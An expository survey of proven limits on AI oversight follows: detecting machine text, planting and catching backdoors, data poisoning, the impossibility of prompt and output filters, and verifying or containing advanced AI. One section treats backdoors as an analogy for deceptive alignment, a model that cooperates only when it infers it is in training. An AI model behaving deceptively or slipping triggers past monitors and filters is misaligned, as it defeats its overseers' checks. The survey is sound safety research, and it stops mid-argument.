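In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on this measure for every possible detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance δ between human and machine text, which is the largest difference in probability that the two sources give to any set of texts:

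AUROC ≤ ½ + δ − δ<sup>2</sup>/2.

In the proof, the texts above any given threshold form a set, so the share of machine texts the detector catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most δ. The catch rate also can't exceed 1. Plotting the highest possible catch rate against the false-alarm rate and taking the area under the curve gives the formula.

If δ is 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can then catch at most 11% of machine texts. Catching 90% at the same false-alarm rate would require a δ of at least 0.89.

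The theorem alone doesn't show that detection gets harder as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues also assume that better models produce text closer to human text. As evidence, they grouped words into five categories and compared sequences of these categories in human text and in the output of four sizes of GPT-2. The distance between the two shrank as the models grew. But grouping words this way discards most of the information in the text, so the measured distance may be much smaller than the real one.

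A developer can also deliberately make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, which makes the model favour certain words according to a secret rule. This can push δ close to 1, where the theorem still holds but allows nearly perfect detection.

Many readers nevertheless took the theorem to hold in general. The 2024 review *Securing Large Language Models* calls it an "impossibility finding" and quotes the claim, from an early version of the paper, that the performance of "even the best-possible detector decreases drastically" as models improve.

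Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one text to work with. Someone investigating a social media account can collect hundreds of posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the distance between a machine's collection and a person's approaches 1 as the collection grows. Sadasivan's formula still applies, but δ now measures the distance between collections.

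Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of machine posts and 45% of human ones, and the posts are otherwise identical. The distance for one post is 0.1, and checking for the phrase gives an AUROC of 0.55, which is below the limit of 0.595. With 100 posts from one account, the detector can count how many contain the phrase. The count averages 55 for a machine and 45 for a person, and the AUROC rises to about 0.92. With 400 posts it exceeds 0.99.

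Chakraborty and colleagues derive a sample size that grows as 1/δ<sup>2</sup>, where δ is the distance between the distributions of human and machine posts, so halving δ quadruples the number of posts. Up to a constant factor, this sample size is always sufficient, although they present it as the number a detector requires. Fewer posts can be enough. For example, if a phrase appeared in a tenth of machine posts and never in human ones, δ would be 0.1, but 29 posts would be enough to catch a machine 95% of the time without any false alarms.

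Similar posts provide less information than independent ones, and an extension of the theorem requires more of them. An account that mixes human and machine posts violates the assumption that all posts come from one source.

In one of the paper's experiments, giving a simple detector two texts instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. If the scores for human and machine texts followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent text would raise it only to about 81%, so some of the gain may have come from other differences between the two tests. The AUROC of ready-made detectors rose from around 50% to 90% with longer texts. Paraphrasing the machine text lowered performance by about 15%, but longer texts still helped.

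*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) also reports the argument that the impossibility result is too pessimistic because it doesn't account for the number or length of the texts a detector has.

The accuracy figures from 2023 can't be carried over to 2026, because Chakraborty and colleagues tested models no newer than Llama 2, and the distance estimates come from GPT-2. In 2026, detection still depends on the setting. Hundreds of posts from one account can reveal a difference too small to see in any single post. One short essay doesn't provide that extra evidence, and if an unwatermarked model that writes very much like a person wrote it, no detector can be reliable. Nobody knows the true distance for long texts from current models, so we can't tell from the theorem alone how close they are to making reliable detection impossible.

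### What the three theorems have in common

All three theorems are still correct. Each assumes that only certain information is available: single unlabelled images, behaviour with no assumption about the planner, or one text from each source. It may be possible to collect image pairs or additional posts, but an assumption about human rationality is harder to obtain safely, because it can't be confirmed from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

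## Hidden triggers and output filters: limits that rest on cryptography

Image pairs, extra posts and assumptions about human rationality help because the learner lacks information. An evaluator with a model's weights may have all the information needed and still fail, because extracting the answer would take too long. Proofs of such computational limits rely on cryptography, which uses problems that are easy to solve with a key and infeasible to solve without it.

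### Differences that no efficient test can find

Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test accepts a sample from either one with almost the same probability. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, where n is a size such as the length of a secret key. "Almost" means the gap between the two probabilities shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n.

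For example, a pseudorandom generator might stretch a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. It can produce at most 2<sup>256</sup> of the 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> strings of that length. Someone with unlimited time could try every seed and distinguish the generator's output from a million coin tosses almost without error. If the generator is secure, no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing.

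Proofs of indistinguishability show how to turn any efficient test that worked into an efficient solution to a problem cryptographers believe is hard. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, so each theorem depends on an assumption that a new algorithm could overturn. The theorems also describe how difficulty grows with n, but don't specify how much computation is needed to break a key of a particular length.

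### Backdoors that an evaluator can't detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor that lets it get the decision it wants on any application by changing a few details. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on the bank's own data wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because ordinary applications don't contain the trigger.

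Their black-box theorem covers any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. With such signatures, only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. Under this assumption, the company can plant a backdoor that a bank can't feasibly detect by submitting inputs to the original and altered classifiers and comparing the outputs, because it can't feasibly find any input on which they differ. Even someone who has seen many doctored applications can't produce a new one without the key.

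The white-box theorems are stronger but cover only two training algorithms. One is random Fourier features, which fits a simple model to randomly generated features of the data. The other trains a network with one hidden layer of random units. For both, even if the bank has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training, it has no efficient way to tell a backdoored classifier from an honest one. The first result assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The second assumes that the planted clique problem is hard, which means finding a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

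Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". For an evaluator who can read the weights, they have proved this only for those two algorithms, which are much simpler than the ones that train language models. They call this white-box result a proof of concept and leave other training algorithms as an open question. The black-box theorem applies to far more algorithms, but it doesn't rule out detection by an evaluator who can read the weights.

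The theorems also limit certificates of robustness. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that changes a classifier's answer. Suppose a training algorithm always produced classifiers without adversarial examples. If someone could backdoor that algorithm undetectably, the backdoored version would produce a classifier in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient algorithm could tell it from a robust one. A certifier who saw only the finished classifier would have to refuse the robust one or risk approving the backdoored one.

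### Catching the trigger when it arrives

An evaluator who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to notice when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, model this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The functions in the game output 0 or 1 and belong to a class F that both players know. The attacker also knows the defender's strategy.

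1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give the wrong answer on x* and may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender reads the function's full description, may draw random inputs labelled by it, and then accepts or rejects the input.

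The class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability close to 1 against every attacker. The defender has white-box access and only has to judge one input, which is much easier than determining whether the whole model is clean.

The attacker can't choose the trigger, x*, and doesn't know it when choosing f. Without this rule, even a very simple class would be impossible to defend. Take functions on twenty-bit inputs that return 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that returns 1 on x*, and an f* that returns 1 on some other random input. The backdoor would then change the output on x* from 1 to 0. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that returns 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated random input, so no strategy could do better than random guessing.

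Under the actual rules, the attacker commits to f first, so f's exception is almost certainly not at x*. The backdoored function must then output 1 on x*. A defender who rejects every input with output 1 fails only about once in a million games.

### Enough time to learn the original

Without limits on computation, whether a class is defendable depends on ε and on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. Functions on a line that output 0 below some threshold and 1 above it have VC dimension 1, because no threshold gives 1 on the lower of two points and 0 on the higher. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable probability of winning is either one half or 1 minus a quantity proportional to ε times the VC dimension, whichever is larger. Detection is therefore reliable when ε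 is far below 1/VC dimension.

The defender can win by trying to work out what the original function would have answered:

1. Draw a batch of about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labelled by the function under suspicion.
2. Predict the answer on the suspect input from the batch alone.
3. Repeat with many fresh batches and take a majority vote.
4. Reject the input if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer.

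Each batch is small enough that it usually contains no input on which f and f* differ. The prediction then reflects the original function even if the defender was given the backdoored one. If the VC dimension is 100 and ε is one in a million, each batch has about 200,000 inputs, and the chance that it includes an altered one is less than 20%. On unaltered data, a known prediction method errs at most 100/200,000 of the time. With enough votes, the defender wins at least 99.8% of games.

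If ε is at least 1/VC dimension, the attacker can always hide. With a VC dimension of 100, there are 100 inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. The attacker makes these inputs equally likely, picks a pattern at random for f and flips the answer at the trigger. The result is also a random pattern, so the defender can't tell it from the original and can only guess.

### When the defender's time is limited

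The prediction method in the second step takes exponential time in general. If a class can be learned efficiently from examples, the defender can substitute an efficient learner and the vote still works. But a class can be easy to defend even if no efficient algorithm can learn it, at least in an idealised model where programs can consult a shared source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues construct such a class in that model. Any two of its functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so an attacker who may change only a tiny share of answers has no backdoored function to choose.

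Defence against hidden triggers fails for Boolean circuits of polynomial size. These networks of AND, OR and NOT gates can carry out any efficient calculation on inputs of a fixed length, including a neural network's. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An obfuscator rewrites a program to make it hard to understand without changing its behaviour. Indistinguishability means that if two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart.

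Roughly, the proof compares three circuits, each of them obfuscated:

- The original computes one bit from the input and a secret key. Without the key, the bit looks random.
- The intermediate circuit behaves identically, but its key no longer determines the answer at the trigger. It stores the correct answer there separately.
- The backdoored circuit is the same as the intermediate one, except that the stored answer is reversed.

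Obfuscation hides the difference between the original and intermediate circuits because they behave identically. The intermediate and backdoored circuits differ only in one stored bit. Without the full key, the correct value of that bit looks random, so the defender can't tell whether the stored value is right. An efficient defender who could distinguish the original circuit from the backdoored one would have to distinguish the circuits in at least one of these two pairs.

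The defender loses this game even when given the complete circuit and the trigger, and even though the attacker changes the answer on only one input. The difficulty is purely computational. A defender with unlimited time would win almost every game, because a class whose members can each be described in R bits has a VC dimension of at most R, and here ε is 2<sup>−n</sup>.

Obfuscation of this strength remains a theoretical tool. *Obfuscation*, a June 2026 essay, explains that cryptographers can now achieve it under reasonable assumptions, but that its running time grows faster than the tenth power of the security parameter. At the usual setting of about 100, that is more than 10<sup>20</sup> steps. The essay expresses hope that researchers will cut this by many orders of magnitude, as happened with cryptographic proofs that were once far too slow to use.

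### A defence that reads the mechanism

Decision trees are much easier to defend. A tree checks one bit of the input at a time, following a branch based on its value, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Christiano and colleagues show that when inputs are uniformly random and the tree has a polynomial number of leaves, the defender can count the bits the tree checked on the suspect input and reject the input if there were too many.

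Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2<sup>−40</sup>, about one in a trillion. Let a and b be the number of questions on the trigger's path through the original tree and the backdoored tree. At least 2<sup>−(a+b)</sup> of all inputs reach the same two leaves as the trigger. The trees disagree on all of those inputs, so a + b must be at least 40. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 2<sup>−20</sup>, so it reaches any such leaf in the original tree less than 0.1% of the time. The trigger therefore almost always has a below 20 and b above 20. A defender who rejects every input that takes 20 or more questions wins more than 99.9% of games.

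This defence runs the tree once and needs no examples, whereas any learning algorithm needs many. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it uses how the function computes its answer. They suspect that similar defences exist for other functions that divide inputs into regions and give one answer in each.

Looking for unusual internal activity doesn't always reveal a backdoor, however. The paper includes a Boolean formula, found by Thomas Read, that has a backdoor at a single input. At every gate in the formula, each possible combination of inputs occurs at least one time in eight, so a monitor that looks for rare combinations at individual gates would miss it. In a rewritten version of the formula, one part is active almost exclusively on the trigger. A defender might therefore need to simplify a function before inspecting it, and finding a simpler form can be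 hard.

### What the game implies for deceptive models

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate when subtle cues suggest it is in training and stops when those cues are missing. Here, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one and x* is an input on which f* doesn't cooperate. Judging one input at a time suits this problem because developers can monitor a model while people use it.

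The weak point is the assumption that the trigger is chosen at random. A deceptive model's trigger is not, because the behaviour arises from the model's design and training data. The learn-and-vote defence may work in the game only because relearning the function avoids a random trigger. If ordinary learning made the first model deceptive, relearning could make its replacements deceptive in the same way, and they would vote for the bad answer.

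Christiano and colleagues find mechanistic defences more promising. If a monitor could recognise a model's process for inferring that it isn't in training, it could flag that process whenever it ran, wherever the trigger came from. But decision trees are almost their only worked example, and nobody can apply a rule about leaf depth to a language model.

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated circuit like the one in their proof. They consider it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to reverse-engineer networks. Developers also have the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks. In the proof, a defender with the original key could compute the correct answer and spot the trigger at once. Christiano and colleagues propose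 new versions of the game in which the defender learns more about how the function was made.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank may not care whether its classifier has a backdoor as long as nobody can use it. Removing a backdoor is a different task from detecting one, so the theorems about detection don't rule out removal.

Christiano and colleagues describe concurrent work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) that takes this approach. The defender can only query a possibly backdoored model and must return answers that are accurate on average, though they need not match the clean model's output on every input. Efficient methods exist for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. For functions that can be largely described by a few simple wave-like components, the defender can efficiently produce an entire clean model.

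A simple function shows why this is possible. Suppose the clean function outputs "odd" if an odd number of certain bits are 1 and "even" otherwise, and the defender doesn't know which bits count. To find the answer for an input x, the defender flips a random selection of its bits and queries the result, then queries an input in which only the flipped positions are 1. If both answers are clean, they differ when the correct answer for x is "odd" and match when it is "even". Each query on its own is a random input, whatever x is, so if a backdoor affects 1% of inputs, both answers are clean at least 98% of the time. A majority vote over several attempts makes errors rare, though the defender never learns whether there was a backdoor.

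This method depends on a rule that links the answer on one input to the answers on others. No such rule is known to hold across a language model's inputs, so these results don't directly give a way to clean the model.

In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues examined three other ways to neutralise a backdoor. In one, the bank requires proof that the company ran the agreed training algorithm with random numbers from a source the bank trusts. This suits cases where the company only supplies computing power, but is much harder to apply when the company also designs the training. In another, the bank trains the classifier a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but the signature-based kind can be made to survive this. It is an open question whether the white-box kind can too.

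The third way is to add random noise to each input before classifying it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can work if the bank knows a limit on how much the company alters an input. But if the company knows what noise to expect, it can prepare a larger or different alteration. In the extreme case, the noise needed to overcome the backdoor would also make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

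### Backdoors installed through training labels

The attackers in these theorems choose the function directly, edit the model or control the randomness in training. Many real attackers would have much less control and might only be able to poison the training data, by adding examples that pair the trigger with a bad response. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that data poisoning can't produce a trigger that is easy to install but computationally infeasible to learn.

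Kaneko uses the term "verifier" for the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The theorem covers attacks in which the model gets information about the verifier only through the labels of the poisoned data. The model must then learn the verifier from labelled examples well enough to react to new triggers and ignore other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source could run the same training and get an equally accurate rule.

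Poisoning can therefore install only a verifier that some efficient algorithm can learn, and the defender can relearn any such verifier with no more examples than the attacker used. Secret keys don't help the attacker, because the defender can see any key that appears in the model's input, and a key that ends up in the weights can only have arrived through the labels.

This doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because the attackers in those theorems use other channels. Kaneko finds that every known cryptographic backdoor, including one its designers wrote directly into a transformer's weights, also uses such channels.

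### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the result on four models with seven to nine billion weights: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The attacker fine-tuned each model to print a fixed hostile phrase when the input was a trigger. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same base model to say whether an input was a trigger.

In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers. Under the easy verifier, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was in the upper half of the range. The hard verifier combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Accuracy in the table is the average of each side's success rates on new triggers and new non-triggers, so 50% is no better than guessing. Each side had the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers.

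| Verifier | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With only ten triggers, both sides were close to guessing even on the easy verifier. On the hard one, the attacker's models classified 82–87% of their own training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. With just 16 numbers, the hard verifier is not cryptographically secure, and Kaneko relies instead on the difficulty of learning it with gradient-based training. The result shows that the same kind of training failed on both sides, but not what a specialised algorithm could recover.

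The second experiment used triggers that required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy, testing a series of sample sizes from 30 to 10,000. The typical numbers were the same or one step apart in that series, and when they differed, the defender needed more. The theorem guarantees equal numbers only if the defender copies the attacker's training exactly, but this defender trained its models to answer yes or no.

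Three published attacks showed a similar balance between attacker and defender. The attacker's average accuracy was 86% and the defender's was 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a statistical pattern of words. These attacks were designed to get past particular detectors, but that did not make their triggers harder to relearn.

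### The defender needs examples of triggers

However, the defender needs representative examples of triggers. A white-box evaluator can label any input by running the model on it, but if triggers are rare, random inputs may include none. Kaneko suggests that examples could come from adversarial testing or from investigations after an incident, though in the latter case the backdoor may already have caused harm.

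In a version of the string experiment, the defender had to find its own examples. An existing tool searched the backdoored model for likely trigger strings, and the model's responses served as labels. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it took about one step more data. At nine strings, some runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples, and at ten, most failed. The defender's training was the same throughout, so the added difficulty came from finding good examples.

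The theorem is also limited by Kaneko's assumption that there is an efficient way to tell from a response whether the backdoor has fired. Anyone with that test and the model can already identify triggers by running the model and checking the response. They don't need the relearned rule for this, though it is useful for blocking triggers before they reach the model or for studying what they have in common. In Christiano's game, by contrast, the backdoor only turns a 0 into a 1, so the output doesn't reveal that anything is wrong. Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover harmful responses that look normal.

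### Filters weaker than the model

Developers also put filters around a model to block harmful requests and answers, whatever their cause. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such filters can't guarantee safety for every model. Its main theorem concerns a prompt filter that can query the model during development, but can't access the weights in use and runs significantly faster than the model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones.

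The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a long, predictable amount of computation to solve. Two further theorems cover any polynomial-time prompt filter, including one slower than the model, but assume that the model cooperates with malicious users. In one, the model and the user share a secret, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. In the other, the model has a public key, which the filter also has, and the proof assumes secure public-key encryption.

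Output filters face a similar limit, even if they use more computation than the model. For every model, there is a second model with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. That standard is chosen as part of the proof. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem matters most for outputs whose consequences are hard to judge, such as a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain customers.

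Impossibility results also apply to filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. Ball and colleagues prove that if a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, then for some models harmful prompts can survive a filter that makes the same kind of edits.

All these theorems prove that a bad model exists. Ball and colleagues accept that their models behave in a contrived way, but point out that vulnerabilities that look artificial in theory have caused real losses. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million through one such flaw in Ethereum contracts. This is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but it doesn't support their broader conclusion that safety "cannot be achieved" with filters outside the model, because the proofs don't show that a filter fails on the particular model it guards.

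Ball and colleagues apply the theorems to a 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, who want to build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals and use it as a guardrail to vet the actions of other systems. Ball and colleagues argue that even a guardrail stronger than the system it checks may miss dangerous outputs. Bengio and colleagues already accept that the guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. If so, Ball and colleagues ask, why would anyone run the untrusted system at all? One possible answer is that two systems can cost the same to run but be good at different things, so a trustworthy guardrail need not be able to do the other system's work.

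The main theorem does not rule out a filter that uses as much computation as the model. Running one on every prompt might double the computation, but a developer could run it on a random 1% instead. If the filter worked, someone who sent 300 harmful prompts would have about a 95% chance of being caught. Most of those prompts would still get through, so sampling only helps where the developer can ban the user and tolerate the failures before the ban.

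Tests of deployed filters measure average performance against attacks that people or programs have tried. In early 2025, Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen both prompts and answers, with 10,000 machine-written attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. In a public contest soon afterwards, four participants still got past all eight levels. These results are compatible with the theorem, which gives no failure rate for ordinary attacks. A version Anthropic described in January 2026 adds probes that read the model's activations, and it refused about 0.05% of real traffic. The probes put it outside the class of methods the theorem covers, but this doesn't prove that it catches every attack.

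### The assumptions in December 2026

AI systems found new attacks on several cryptographic problems in the autumn of 2026, so it matters which theorem depends on which problem.

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Undetectable backdoor in any classifier, black-box (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Digital signatures |
| Undetectable backdoor with random Fourier features, white-box | Hard lattice problems |
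| Undetectable backdoor with one hidden layer, white-box | Hardness of planted clique |
| Circuits not defendable (Christiano and colleagues) | One-way functions and obfuscation |
| Learn-and-vote defence; decision trees | Nothing unproved |
| Limit on poisoning (Kaneko) | Nothing unproved |
| Fast prompt filters and all efficient output filters (Ball and colleagues) | Time-lock puzzles |
| Prompt filters, with a shared secret or a public key | One-way functions or public-key encryption |

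The lattice results came from Anthropic in November. Cryptographers use both unstructured lattices and structured ones, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption faster. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), by cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, describes a new quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. If the size parameter n grows while another, the rank, stays fixed, the running time grows roughly as n<sup>log n</sup>, much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), calls the dependence on rank the most important new detail, because the running time is exponential in a power of the rank.

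The attack is far from practical. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest version of the current standards this way would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. The standards use values of n between 256 and 1,024, but the attack's advantage appears only when n is extremely large (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theoretical case for their security.

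The white-box backdoor for random Fourier features is probably less exposed to the new attack. Its proof relies on the hardness of Continuous Learning With Errors, which appears to rest on lattices without special structure. This is an inference from how Goldwasser and colleagues state their assumption, since CIRG's assessment doesn't discuss backdoors. If the inference is right, the autumn's results make this theorem slightly more secure. Even if it is wrong, an evaluator would need an enormous quantum computer to turn the attack into a backdoor detector.

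A separate result affects a wider range of problems. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles require exponential time. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, an exposition written largely by ChatGPT, uses the refutation to derive attacks that run on ordinary computers, first against structured lattices and then against general lattice problems. But the theorems about backdoors and filters need only rule out polynomial-time tests, and these attacks are much slower. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

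The news about older cryptography may matter more. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the systems, but said that the findings don't affect the new post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Three days earlier, US agencies had said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, which had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

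If RSA is affected, the filter theorems have less support. The original time-lock puzzle requires a long series of squarings modulo the product of two large primes, and anyone who can find the primes can take a shortcut, so a fast method of factoring would defeat it. This too is an inference, because nobody has published the weaknesses. The theorems would still hold if some other kind of time-lock puzzle is secure, and the version with a shared secret needs only one-way functions. The black-box backdoor theorem also needs only one-way functions, because cryptographers can build digital signatures from any one-way function.

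Obfuscation is harder to assess. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2021 construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai. It uses elliptic curves, among other ingredients, so a serious weakness in elliptic curves could undermine the construction. *Obfuscation* describes other constructions that rely heavily on lattices. The theorem about circuits needs only one secure obfuscator to exist.

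## Undecidability and worst-case verification

Faster algorithms could overturn the cryptographic limits above, but no algorithm or computer could overturn an undecidability result such as Turing's halting theorem or Rice's theorem (1953). Several papers apply Rice's theorem to AI and conclude that nobody can verify that an advanced system is safe, but the theorem shows much less than that.

### Rice's theorem

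Rice's theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning what the program outputs for each input and whether it outputs anything. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial property of this kind, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

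The proof turns any such algorithm into a solution to the halting problem:

1. Suppose a checker can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.
2. Suppose also that a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property. If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.
3. Choose a program Q that has the property.
4. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, write a new program that first runs M on w. If that run finishes, the new program does whatever Q would do with the new program's own input.
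5. If M halts on w, the new program computes the same function as Q and has the property. If M never halts, the new program runs forever on every input and lacks it.
6. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore settles whether M halts on w, which no algorithm can do for every M and w.

### From halting to containment

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this argument to a hypothetical AI that far surpasses the best human minds. Their definition of containment requires a procedure that blocks a program whenever running it would harm people and allows it otherwise. Their proof uses a program that does harm exactly when some other computation halts, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem.

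The undecidability proof shows that no procedure can correctly judge every program. To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its inputs include everything those programs could receive. But a machine that can run any program need not run every program it encounters. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes further still, although the text correctly describes the result as about a single algorithm.

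The next month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which explains that the theorem rules out a single procedure that decides every program, but does not rule out a proof about a particular program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers can also write code that is easier to verify, and could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

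An example from Alfonseca and colleagues now illustrates this reply. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it halts, and no algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. Their preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), notes that busy beavers were known only for programs with fewer than five states. The best five-state candidate ran for 47,176,870 steps, and in 2024 an online collaboration proved that no halting five-state program runs longer. The collaboration settled most of the programs with general methods and the few that remained with individual proofs.

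The reply doesn't imply that every safe program can be proved safe. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and does harm if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem those axioms can't prove that it is safe. CSER also accepts that a complex program may be unpredictable in practice. Developers can avoid programs they can't prove safe, but only if they choose the design with verification in mind.

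### Programs that are built for checking

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building systems from components with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. In the simplest design, a program called a judge checks each output of a model and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. If the model and the judge always finish and the judge is correct, the combined system is safe whatever happens inside the model. The difficulty is then in writing a correct judge.

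Melo and colleagues also argue that a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable, but halting alone isn't enough. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program M for n steps and does harm if M has finished by then. It halts on every n, but it is safe for every n only if M never halts. Alignment is decidable in Melo and colleagues' main example because the input has a fixed length of L bits, so a verifier can try all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs. A fixed limit on the total number of steps also makes alignment decidable, because the program can then read only a limited amount of input.

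A language model that must stop after a fixed number of words always halts, but an agent that keeps calling the model until it considers a task finished may never halt. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

Every real system has finite memory, so its properties are decidable in principle. Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, because their context windows and numerical precision are finite. This offers little practical help, because the relevant limit is how much computation a verifier needs. A model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, for example, has 2<sup>16,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>4,816</sup>, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

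### Why finite networks are hard to verify

Many verification tools are designed for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit is on when its weighted input is positive, and it then outputs that input. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes which units are on, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to check. But 300 units have 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, on-off patterns.

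In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input to a ReLU network violates a linear requirement is NP-complete. This is because ReLU units can carry out logic. If x, y and z are each 0 or 1, then 1 − x computes "not x", and 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z) computes "x or y or z". With n such clauses, adding up their values, subtracting n − 1 and applying ReLU gives 1 only if all of them are true. Deciding whether the network can output 1 is then the same as deciding whether all the clauses can be true at once, which is a standard NP-complete problem. Extra units can handle inputs between 0 and 1.

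Unlike Rice's theorem, this result doesn't apply to every non-trivial property. A single run is enough to check whether a network gives a safe answer to one specified input. The difficulty comes from requirements that cover a huge number of inputs.

### Agarwal's trilemma

A sound verifier never approves a system that lacks the required property, and a complete verifier never rejects one that has it. Agarwal argues that no verifier can be both sound and complete and also run in time polynomial in the size of the system when the property must hold over an open-ended or unbounded set of inputs.

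Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests no input in that interval gets identical outputs from both.

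Agarwal uses the same idea to calculate how many aligned classifiers a sound verifier must reject:

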